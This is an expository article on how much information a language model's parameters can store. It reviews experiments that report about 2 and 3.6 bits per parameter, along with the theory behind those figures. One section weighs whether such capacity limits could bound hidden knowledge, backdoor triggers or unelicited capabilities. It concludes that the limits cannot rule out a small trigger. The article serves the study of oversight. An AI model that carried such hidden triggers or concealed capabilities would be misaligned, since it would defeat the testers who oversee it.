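# How much information a language model can store, and what that says about hidden capabilities

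## What it means for a model to store a bit

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and it produces whole answers by repeating that step. The program itself is short, and models differ mostly in their parameters, also called weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training repeatedly adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text.

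Whatever a model retains from training has to fit in its parameters. In experiments since 2024, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on invented biographies and about 3.6 when trained on random strings. These figures matter for AI safety because nobody can test a model on every possible input, so testers may miss facts that a model stores but leaves out of its answers, or behavior that appears only under rare conditions. A limit on what the parameters can store seems to limit what testers could be missing, but how useful that limit is depends on what the bits measure.

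### Bits, entropy and an invented person

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Two bits settle a choice among four, three bits a choice among eight, and in general a choice among $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew the attributes at random, so they could compute exactly how much information each biography held. A birth date in their data combines one of 12 months, one of 28 days and one of 200 years, which gives 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits. Sixteen yes/no questions, each halving the remaining dates, are almost enough to identify one. The information in the other attributes is calculated the same way.

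| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Working city | follows from employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Whole person, without the name | | 47.6 |

The random draws are independent, so their bits add up. The working city adds no bits per person, because Allen-Zhu and Li set it to the city of the employer's headquarters. A model that stores the employer and a list of 263 headquarters can derive the city. The list takes some bits, but the model needs to store it only once, however many people there are.

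The possible values of a real attribute are rarely equally likely. Entropy extends the count to unequal probabilities. It is the average information in an outcome, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its tosses are more predictable.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) applies this to real facts, such as the year an institution was founded. Common sense narrows the year to somewhere between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 9 bits unknown. Those bits are incompressible information, meaning the model can't derive them by reasoning from anything else it holds, so the weights must store them in full.

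Whether a model saves space on facts it could derive is a separate, empirical question. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that could reproduce every fact in a list. Some lists were purely random. In others, some facts followed from the rest: if A is B's sibling, for example, then B is A's sibling. From 360 facts upward, the lists with derivable facts fit in smaller networks than the random ones. But this saving appeared only after an extensive search over training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, both kinds of list needed equally large networks.

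### From probabilities to code lengths

Researchers measure how many bits a trained model holds about a text by using a link between prediction and compression that Claude Shannon established in 1948. Suppose two people have copies of the same model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. They can agree on short codes for texts to which the model gives high probability and long codes for the others. The best possible code for a text with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits long, so a text with probability one half needs 1 bit and a text with probability one in 1,024 needs 10.

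A language model's probability for a string is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the code length is a sum over tokens. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) compute this length from the model's probabilities, so they don't need to produce the compressed file.

The drop in code length then measures how much information the weights contain. Without any information about an invented person, the best probability for the right birth date is 1 in 67,200, which gives a code length of about 16 bits. If a trained model gives the right date a probability of one half, the code length is 1 bit, so the weights must contain about 15 bits about that date. This measure counts partial knowledge, which a test of right and wrong answers would miss. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the code length of only the tokens that state facts, because a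 stock phrase about "mentorship and guidance" is easy to predict and contains no information about the person.

A drop in the number of bits needed to encode a sequence must also be measured from the right starting point, as one case in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) illustrates. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers attach to a finished model. Here it was trained on sequences of random tokens, each containing 704 bits. Before this training, the underlying model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a sequence, more than the sequence contains, because a model trained on ordinary text assigns most of its probability to ordinary text. With the largest training set, the average fell to about 840 bits even for random sequences outside that set, so the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens. Measuring the drop from 1,068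 bits would suggest that the adapter stored 228 bits per sequence. The correct figure is zero, measured from 704 bits, because encoding a training sequence never took fewer bits than the sequence contains.

Getting a model to print a string is weaker evidence that the model has memorized it than a short code length is. Morris and colleagues point out that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string. A model can print "cat" a thousand times on request without having memorized that string, and it can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum in training.

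### Long outputs from short programs

Entropy is a property of a random source, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity of a single string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, the number $2^{100{,}000}$ has 30,103 digits. That many random digits would contain 100,000 bits, but a program of a dozen or so characters can print this number. No general procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, so researchers use code lengths as upper bounds on it. If a model compresses a string, the string has a short description, but a string that the model fails to compress may have one too.

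For abilities, as opposed to facts, the number of different things a model can do is a poor guide to the number of bits it needs to do them. A table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers would have on the order of $10^{20}$ entries, but the rule for addition can be written in a few lines.

### The counting argument

For content without a short description, a hard limit follows from counting. A file of $C$ bits can take at most $2^C$ different values. Now take a list of $N$ facts, each of which could equally well have been any of $T$ values, so that there are $T^N$ possible lists. The same weights, run by the same program on the same questions, give the same answers. If the weights are to reproduce the list perfectly, whichever list it happens to be, then each possible list needs a file of its own. Hence

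$$2^C \geq T^N, \quad \text{or} \quad C \geq N \log_2 T.$$

Storing a million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, at 47.6 bits each, takes at least 47.6 million bits, or about 6 megabytes, not counting their names. This minimum applies to any method of storage, so better training can't lower it. A file just ten bits too small can reproduce at most one in 1,024 of the possible lists.

The bound depends on the dataset being random. Allen-Zhu and Li note that no such bound exists for one fixed dataset, because somebody could write that dataset into the program and leave the weights with nothing to store. The argument limits how many unpredictable things a model can get right, but for the same reason it puts little constraint on a single known behaviour.

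### The file size, and how little of it training fills

The most certain value for $C$ is the size of the weights file. Most recent models store each weight in the 16-bit format bf16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for the finer digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, whose 405 billion parameters fill about 810 gigabytes. That is about 6.5 trillion bits, and the model can't contain more incompressible information than that.

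The actual limit is lower because the format wastes space. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and a few of those account for most weights, so the eight exponent bits carry about 2.6 bits of information. They recoded the exponents and shrank models to around 11 bits per weight, with outputs that were identical bit for bit. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 10.6 bits per weight for several other models, and *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 to 12 for models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

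Even 11 bits per weight doesn't estimate what a model has learned, because the random weights it starts training with also compress badly, though they contain no information about any text. The relevant measure is capacity, the most information about its training data that a model of a given size can hold. Experimenters measure it by training on more and more random content until the stored amount stops growing. Dividing capacity by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. If a figure of 2 bits per parameter carries over from small models, Llama-3.1-405B would hold about 100 gigabytes of facts in its 810-gigabyte file.

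The ceiling is also a useful check on surprising claims. Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Their largest list had 49,920 facts, about 700,000 bits, and the layers of the network that memorized it had 4,617 parameters. That would be about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. The rest of the storage is in the embedding table, which has a row of adjustable numbers for every token and made up 99% of all parameters in that network. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest lists. Anyone reporting such a figure should say which parameters it includes.

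The file size sets an upper limit by arithmetic, while a measured capacity is the most that a particular training method has stored in the model. Morris and colleagues describe their measurement as a lower bound, because training does not necessarily find the best possible weights.

### Two bits per weight in 1964, and the VC dimension

For one very simple network, a capacity well below the file size has a proof. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many random patterns with random yes/no labels such a unit can get right. There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ patterns. Provided that no $d$ of the patterns are linearly dependent, the number of labelings that some choice of weights achieves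 is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

When $N = 2d$, the perceptron can produce exactly half of all labelings. With two weights and four patterns, for instance, it can produce 8 out of 16. As $d$ grows, the transition sharpens, until the perceptron can almost always learn slightly fewer than $2d$ random patterns but almost never slightly more. Each label is one bit, so the perceptron stores two bits per weight.

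Cover published the geometric proof in a journal in 1965, and Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in 1988 with methods from statistical physics. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* recounts both results and shows that the capacity can drop below two when similar patterns need different labels. Cover's weights are real numbers with unlimited digits, so the limit comes from what a weighted sum can express rather than from file size. The proof covers only a single unit with one layer of weights, so it doesn't explain the two bits per parameter in transformers.

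The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971, is a stricter measure of capacity. It is the largest number of inputs to which a class of yes/no functions can assign every possible combination of labels. For rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold", the VC dimension is 1. A threshold can give a single number either label, but no threshold gives yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. For straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side, it is 3. A line can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. For Cover's perceptron it is $d$, half of his $2d$, because the VC dimension requires every labeling to work and he required only that a random one should.

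A model with few parameters can still have a large VC dimension. The rule "yes if $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive" has only one parameter, $\theta$, but its VC dimension is infinite because the endless digits of $\theta$ can encode labels for any number of points. If $\theta is stored in 16 bits, there are at most $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ different rules, which can produce every labeling of at most 16 points. Likewise, any model stored in a file of $C$ bits has a VC dimension of at most $C$.

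### What could be hidden, and two ways to count it

Ordinary testing could miss three kinds of content. Hidden knowledge consists of facts that researchers can read from a model's internal state more reliably than from its answers. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An unelicited capability is something a model hasn't done in tests but could do with the right prompt or a little more training.

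Capacity accounting is an attempt to limit hidden content by counting bits. One form of it is the total bound, the maximum number of bits a model can hold. Li uses the bound in reverse: if a model demonstrably holds a certain number of bits of facts, its parameter count must be at least that number divided by the bits per parameter. The total bound can rule out hidden content that is large and random. For example, a model with 10 million parameters in bf16 cannot contain the particulars of a billion invented people, whatever its developers did. But the bound cannot rule out something as small as a trigger of five tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, which takes 83 bits to specify.

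The other form of the argument is to subtract the capacity already accounted for and conclude that anything hidden must fit in the rest. Li comes close to this by writing the parameter count as a sum of shares for facts, for procedures such as reasoning, and for language, though he does so to argue about scaling, not to search for anything hidden. Subtraction could give a tighter limit than the total bound, but researchers would have to measure both the total capacity and the explained part very precisely, in the same units. Consider a model with a billion parameters and 2 billion bits of capacity, of which researchers have explained 99%. The remaining 20 million bits could store facts about 420,000 invented people, or a great many triggers. If the true capacity were 2.1 bits per parameter instead of 2, the remainder would be six times as large.

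Both forms cover only the weights. A prompt also carries information, and a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold up to 16,600 bits, enough to describe about 350 of the invented people to a model that wasn't trained on them. A model with a search engine can answer questions about facts that its weights don't contain, and one that writes notes to a disk and reads them later has a memory whose size doesn't depend on its number of parameters.

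## Two bits per parameter in models trained on invented biographies

Both forms of capacity accounting need a figure for how much a model's weights can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when they trained networks with a million to half a billion parameters on their invented biographies. The figure held across that range once training was long enough.

### The biographies and the networks

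The datasets describe between 10,000 and 20 million people. Each person has one of 160 million possible names and the attributes listed in the previous section. A program describes each person in six sentences, picking one of 50 templates for each sentence and shuffling the order. It writes a new version every time the person comes up in training. Each appearance of a fact counts as one exposure, whatever the wording, so 1,000 exposures to a person typically means 1,000 different biographies with the same content.

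Random attributes make the information countable, and they also prevent a model from inferring one attribute from another. A model can guess many facts about real people this way, because a surname hints at a birthplace and a birth year hints at a graduation year. A model that beats chance on independently drawn attributes must have stored something about the person.

Most of the networks follow GPT-2, a design that OpenAI published in 2019, but with a newer way of encoding word positions. They start from random weights, so they contain no facts before training. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count unused parameters. The biographies use only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so the embedding rows for the other tokens are unused. Excluding them reduces the parameter count of the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million to 88 million. Including them would lower its bits per parameter by almost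 30%.

### Turning predictions into a minimum number of bits

The counting argument for a list of facts assumed a model that gets every fact right. Real networks often put only part of their probability on the right answer, and they also have to learn which names exist. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version that covers both cases, the bit-complexity lower bound (Theorem 3.2).

The core of the proof concerns a single fact with $T$ equally likely values. Suppose that training can end in at most $W$ different weights files. A network answers by sampling, so fix the random numbers that it uses. Its answer then depends only on the file, which leaves at most $W$ different answers, and these can be right for at most $W$ of the $T$ possible facts. The probability $p$ of a right answer, averaged over the possible facts, is therefore at most $W/T$. Rearranging gives

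$$\log_2 W \geq \log_2 T - \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

The left side is the size of the weights file in bits. The right side is the fact's entropy minus the code length the network assigns to it, which is the drop in code length from the previous section. For a long list of facts, the numbers of options multiply and so do the probabilities, so the logarithms add. Experimenters measure average code lengths instead of average probabilities, which can only make the right side smaller, so the inequality still holds.

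For $N$ invented people, the bound is approximately

$$\text{stored bits} \geq N\,(\log_2 N_0 - L_{\text{name}}) + N\,(\log_2 S_0 - L_{\text{attr}}).$$

$N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, with $\log_2 S_0 = 47.6$. $L_{\text{name}}$ and $L_{\text{attr}}$ are the average numbers of bits needed to encode a person's name and attributes using the trained network. If the attributes still take 10 bits on average, the weights must contain 37.6 bits about each person.

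Names are different because even a perfect network can't predict whose biography comes next. At best, it gives each of the $N$ people a probability of $1/N$, so $L_{\text{name}}$ is $\log_2 N$, which leaves $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits per name.

The full theorem has a third term for learning the lists of possible values, such as the names of the 300 universities. Allen-Zhu and Li drop it for the biographies, where the lists are short compared with the number of people.

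With 10 million people, each name takes $\log_2(160/10) = 4$ bits and each person's attributes take 47.6, so the dataset contains 516 million bits, or about 65 megabytes. (An exact count of the ways to choose 10 million names from 160 million gives 5.4 bits per name, which would raise the total by less than 3%.) At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 258 million parameters to store it. The network Allen-Zhu and Li trained on this dataset has dimensions that imply roughly 255 million parameters. Training took eight and a half days on 64 A100 processors.

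The theorem gives only a minimum for how much information the weights contain. Any claim that they can't hold more rests on experiments, and Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter when they used random strings and a different way of measuring.

### Two bits at 1,000 exposures, one at 100

When each person appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter on datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people, and no network stored more than 2.3. The networks learned a dataset almost perfectly when it held no more than 1.8 bits of information per parameter. Depth and width made little difference, although networks with a single layer did slightly worse. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left storage capacity unchanged, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

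To check whether the figure was specific to biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li also built datasets in which each person has a set of numbered IDs made of random strings. They varied the number of IDs from 1 to 50, the length of the strings from 1 to 50 tokens, and the number of possible strings from 10 to 10,000. The peak stayed at 2 bits per parameter or slightly above.

With only 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model stores its rarer facts at this lower rate.

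Evidence from Basareh and colleagues suggests that much longer training would not push the figure well above 2. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter across datasets that differed in size by a factor of 32. Curves fitted to the results ruled out steady growth and were consistent with a plateau. However, their networks were tiny, with at most about 320,000 parameters.

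### Architecture affects learning speed more than capacity

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Researchers often assume that the MLP stores the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by shrinking the MLP and then removing it. They also tested the designs used in the Llama and Mistral models.

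| Network | Capacity at 1,000 exposures | Capacity at 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 2 bits per parameter | about 1 bit per parameter |
| MLP at a quarter of its size | same | about the same |
| No MLP | same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| Llama and Mistral designs | about the same | up to 1.3 times lower |
| 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

Attention can evidently store facts too, since networks without an MLP reached the same figure after enough training. Llama and Mistral do worse at 100 exposures because their gated MLP, which multiplies two sets of intermediate results together, is harder to train. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced Llama's gated MLP with an ordinary one, most of the gap closed.

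A follow-up paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), limits training to 100 exposures because longer training hides the differences between designs. Linear models, which compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, stored about 40% more than transformers. Adding small "Canon layers", which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it, raised the amount a transformer stored by 10 to 15% and its parameter count by half a percent. These are differences in how fast a network learns, so they don't show that one design can ultimately store more.

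The last row of the table covers mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLPs and send each token through only one or a few of them. With 32 experts, a token used about 9% of the parameters, yet capacity per parameter fell by only a factor of 1.3. An upper bound on what such a model could contain must therefore count all its parameters, including those a given token doesn't use.

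### Junk data leaves capacity unused

Web text is full of details that are hardly worth learning, such as the serial number of a random product. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training tokens from biographies of people they wanted the network to learn about. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that each person rarely came up. When each of the useful people came up 100 times in training, the network's capacity for facts about them fell from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05.

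Longer training recovered much of the loss. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, capacity with junk was 3 times lower after 300 exposures, 1.5 times lower after 600 and 1.3 times lower after 1,000. After 1,000 exposures, capacity was still only about 0.8 bits per parameter with junk, compared with 2 without it.

The junk slowed down learning. It didn't take up space in the weights that the useful facts needed, because the networks learned almost nothing about the 100 million people. When the seven eighths instead consisted of repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, capacity for the useful facts didn't change.

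Allen-Zhu and Li marked good sources by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web crawler might put "wikipedia.org" at the top of a Wikipedia article. They didn't tell the model what the token meant, but it cut the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold, and at 300 exposures the loss disappeared.

These results weaken the case for estimating a model's hidden content by subtracting explained bits from total capacity. A model trained on unsorted web text may hold far fewer facts than its size allows because its training was inefficient. A large unexplained remainder could then be mostly unused capacity, which the subtraction can't distinguish from hidden content.

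### Stored facts and usable facts

A network that completes "Anya Briar Forger was born on" with the right date may still fail when someone asks for her birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li call a fact extractable if the model can also give it in answer to a question. They tested this by fine-tuning each network (training the finished model further on a narrower task) on questions and answers about half the people, then asking about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies. The networks answered these questions about as accurately as they completed the biographies. Only networks at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of 1.2.

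That success depended on the varied wording. In another version of the data, each person had a single fixed biography, which the networks saw 1,000 times. The networks stored only slightly fewer bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work had found that almost none of the facts learned from such data can be extracted. A tester who asks questions could therefore find almost all the facts in one model and almost none in another that stores nearly as much information about the same people. The tester could detect the facts in both models by measuring code length, but only if they already had the biographies.

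Rewording the biographies barely reduces how much a network can store. When Llama 2 wrote 40 biographies of each person, adding irrelevant details of its own, the networks still stored almost 2 bits per parameter. But *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* found in a 2026 experiment that two formats can compete. Models with 35 million parameters were trained on 15,000 invented people, each described both in a biography and in question-and-answer pairs. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly, but their biography accuracy was higher when each format had its own separate tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, such a model could hold about 4,700 bits per person. Unless the profiles were very long, the models had plenty of capacity to spare, so the formats were competing over what training managed to store, not over the models' total capacity.

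### Looped models and a replication

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested whether a network can store more by using the same parameters several times. Their looped networks pass the text through the same stack of layers four times before predicting the next token. The researchers trained looped and ordinary networks of 1 million to 40 million parameters on up to 500,000 invented people, with 1,000 exposures to each person. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

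Looping did improve what the networks could do with a small amount of knowledge. In a second test, Zhu and colleagues had networks evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, modulo 23, without writing down any intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, an ordinary two-layer network got 7.5% right, and an ordinary network with twelve separate layers got 35%. A two-layer network that ran its layers six times got 78%. The two-layer networks had the same number of parameters but differed tenfold in accuracy, so a capacity figure is a poor guide to what a model can do.

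Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) replicated the biography experiment in *Linger and Lose* and got somewhat lower figures. They gave networks slightly more facts than the networks could hold, at 2.25 bits per parameter, and trained them for 1,000 exposures. A network with 27 million parameters stored 1.72 bits per parameter, and one with 47 million stored 1.62. Part of the shortfall arises because the parameter count includes separate tables of weights for reading tokens and for predicting them, whereas GPT-2 uses one table for both. Excluding both tables from the count raises the figures to 1.97 and 1.79.

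Training results also varied between runs. About 70% of the way through training, one of the three runs at the larger size lost part of what it had learned, and the 1.62 figure excludes that run. In the runs that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined in detail, the overloaded networks learned the day and year of people's birth dates almost perfectly but predicted the month no better than chance.

### Would Wikipedia fit in 7 billion parameters?

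Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. This extrapolates 14-fold from their largest networks, but their estimate of how much the textbooks contain is weaker than the extrapolation.

They start from 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and at most 16 billion in textbooks, assuming 100,000 distinct textbooks of 160,000 words each. They don't measure how many bits those 20.5 billion words contain, but the total stays under 14 billion bits only if the average is below 0.7 bits per word. Their sample biography carries about 52 bits, including the name, in 54 words, or nearly 1 bit per word. At that density, the whole collection would hold about 20 billion bits and need a model with about 10 billion parameters, while Wikipedia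 alone would need only about 2 billion. Ordinary prose is probably less dense than a list of random facts, so the claim is plausible as a rough estimate of the space required.

How much the model stores depends on how it is trained. It would store about 14 billion bits if it saw each fact about 1,000 times during training, and about 7 billion if it saw each fact 100 times. If the training data also contained seven parts of unmarked junk to one part of useful text, the 7 billion would fall to about 0.35 billion, a fortieth of the original 14 billion.

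Real facts also differ from the invented ones in ways that these figures don't capture. Many are correlated, which reduces the storage they need if training finds the pattern. They are also repeated unevenly, with a few appearing very often and most rarely. Basareh and colleagues found that the required network size grew in much the same way with uneven repetition as with equal repetition. But even the rarest fact in their data appeared at every training step, up to 40,000 times, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a fact that appears only five times. A general-purpose model must also use some of its parameters for grammar and reasoning, which the template sentences barely require.

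In 2024, Lu and colleagues gave a far less optimistic estimate. Extrapolating from models trained on simple factual statements, they estimated that memorizing Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about 1 trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues point out that those models were trained for only 50 to 200 passes over the data, although Lu and colleagues' own tests showed that recall kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

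## About 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on strings of random tokens. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, nearly twice the figure for models trained on invented biographies, although both teams used versions of GPT-2. Anyone who uses 2 bits per parameter to estimate the most hidden content a model could hold needs to know why the figures differ and whether either one is really a maximum.

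### Data with nothing to generalize

Each string has 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704 bits.

Ordinary text would make the result hard to interpret. A model may encode an English passage in few bits because it memorized that passage during training, which Morris and colleagues call unintended memorization, or because it learned enough English to predict passages it has never seen, which is generalization.

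A model trained on random tokens can't generalize to new strings. Earlier tokens in a string don't help predict later ones, so even with perfect knowledge of the source, the best prediction gives all 2,048 possible tokens the same probability at every position. No model can encode new strings from this source in fewer than 704 bits on average. If a trained model encodes one of its training strings in 300 bits, the other 404 bits must have come from training on that string.

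### From code lengths to capacity

For a dataset of $N$ strings, Morris and colleagues subtract the code length under the trained model from the entropy of the data:

$$\text{stored bits} = 704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i)}.$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to string $x_i$. A model that has learned nothing gives every string a probability of $2^{-704}$, so it scores zero. A model that has learned every string still scores slightly less than $704N$ because, as with the names in the biographies, it can't predict which string comes next. With 10,000 strings, this lowers the score by about 13 bits per string, so the model can store at most 6.9 million of the dataset's 7.04 million bits.

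The researchers repeated the measurement with datasets of different sizes and took the highest result as the model's capacity. Their networks had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, stored in bf16. Every run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. They trained each combination of network and dataset size five times, each time with a different random seed for the starting weights and the strings.

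As the datasets grew, the amount stored at first rose almost in line with their entropy, because the networks learned nearly everything. Then it levelled off. The maximum was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits each.

One of the networks, with eight layers and 6.86 million parameters, stored 25.1 million bits, or about 3.7 bits per parameter. That is roughly 3 megabytes, or the full content of 35,600 strings. Spread over a dataset of a million strings, the same amount would be 25 bits per string, and the average code length would fall from 704 bits to 679. We can't tell from the total whether a network has memorized some strings completely or stored a little information about all of them.

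Morris and colleagues also tested whether the constant depended on the strings' length or vocabulary size. They assumed that a network stores the whole dataset or about 3.64 bits per parameter, whichever is less, and used this rule to predict results for other lengths and vocabulary sizes. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average. The constant is therefore not specific to 64-token strings, although these tests used only a small network and random tokens.

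### Full weights or unfinished training

A plateau can also appear because training ends before the weights are full. A million training steps with 2,048 strings per step give about 2 billion exposures, so the model sees each string about 57,500 times in a dataset of 35,600 strings but only 256 times in a dataset of 8 million. Basareh and colleagues point out that a fixed number of steps puts large datasets at a disadvantage.

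Training curves that Morris and colleagues published for one of their networks show the effect. Across a wide range of dataset sizes, the final amounts stored were within about 3% of each other. With the two largest datasets, the network stored less, by roughly 20% for about 4 million strings and roughly 45% for about 8 million. The researchers expect that longer training would have closed the gap. These shortfalls don't affect the capacity estimate, which uses only the dataset size at which each network stored the most.

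It is harder to rule out that a different training method would have raised the whole plateau. When Basareh and colleagues trained on random batches of facts, a single unlucky batch could undo progress that took many steps to recover. They fit the same facts into narrower networks by using the entire dataset at every step. They also found that the number of steps needed rose steeply as a network approached the smallest size that could hold the data, so training for a fixed number of steps tends to stop short of the limit.

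### Why published constants range from 0.8 to 5

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured a lower capacity, 0.785 bits per parameter, in small transformers that learned random labels for random inputs. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) found a higher capacity, about 5 bits per parameter, in recurrent networks, which read an input step by step while updating an internal state.

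| What the networks learned | What counts as stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (small transformers) | Labels only | Up to 5,000 exposures | 0.785 |
| Invented biographies | Names and attributes, including partial knowledge | 1,000 exposures | about 2 |
| Lists of random facts | Complete lists, with no errors | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Random strings | Every token, including partial knowledge | A million steps | 3.5 to 3.6 |
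| Random yes/no labels (recurrent networks) | Labels only | Hundreds to thousands of tuning runs | 3 to 6 |

Different rules for what counts as stored explain some of the variation in the estimates. Basareh and colleagues give a network credit only if its top answer is right for every fact in the list, so a network that knows 99% of a longer list counts as a failure. The string experiment gives credit for any rise in the probability of the right token. But the biography experiment also counts partial knowledge, and its estimate was still only about 2 bits per parameter.

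Collins and colleagues used a stricter rule than Morris and colleagues and got a higher figure. They counted only whether each answer was right, ignoring how confident the network was. If a network gets a share $p$ of $b$ random yes/no labels right, the stored information is

$$b\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr).$$

A network that gets 90% of 1,000 labels right has stored 531 bits, not 900, because correcting its errors would require finding out which labels are wrong.

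Training effort explains much of the difference between the results of the two label experiments. Collins and colleagues had a program search for the best training settings, including the number of labels, and each search took hundreds to thousands of complete training runs. Song and Ye used the settings from their main experiments on the point at which models begin to generalize. Those settings discourage memorization, because strong weight decay pulled every parameter towards zero and dropout randomly switched off a fifth of certain intermediate values at each step. Their networks were also tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters.

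Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gap between facts and strings. The strings had 57,500 exposures and the facts had 1,000, but Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still found about 2 bits per parameter. The method of counting parameters doesn't explain the gap either, because the 6.86 million parameters in the string experiment include the token table, just as the biography count includes the rows in use.

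The task probably matters too. In a random string, all 64 tokens are unpredictable and count toward the measured storage. A biography contains a lot of fixed phrasing that the network has to learn but that doesn't count, and the network also has to connect each name with attributes that can come in any order. A list of facts has no phrasing, but the network has to combine two tokens, the subject and the relation, to produce each answer. None of these papers tested strings and facts under otherwise identical conditions, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the task.

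Basareh and colleagues varied the form of their facts while keeping the total at 9,216, going from 9,216 subjects with one relation each to 96 subjects with 96 relations each. This shifted most of the parameters from the token table into the network's layers, and the smallest width that worked rose from 6 to about 45. Yet the sizes they report imply that the networks stored between 1.8 and 2.2 bits per parameter in every case.

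Changing the architecture had a larger effect. Basareh and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the design of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To store 6,240 facts, containing 68,780 bits, this network needed a width of only 6, whereas GPT-2 needed about 14. With 2,083 different tokens, a token table of width 6 has about 12,500 parameters, and the single layer adds a few hundred. The network therefore stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if it uses the same table for reading and predicting tokens, or 2.7 if it uses two. The GPT-2 network stored 2.1. This result suggests that, at least among very small networks, there are exceptions to the rule of 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li call universal across the designs they tested.

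### An achieved value is a lower bound

Each of these constants comes from trained networks. If a network stores 3.6 bits per parameter, networks of that design can store at least that much, but other values of the same parameters might store more. Training can settle on values far from the best possible, which can make a design's capacity look lower than it is. Collins and colleagues found that the simplest recurrent networks were much harder to train than the more elaborate ones, but had slightly higher capacity after heavy tuning.

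A safety argument needs an upper bound on how much a model of a given size can contain. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem gives only a minimum, though their statement that language models "can and only can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter" sounds like an upper bound. Song and Ye are more careful and describe each of their maxima as an achieved value, "not an architecture-wide capacity upper bound".

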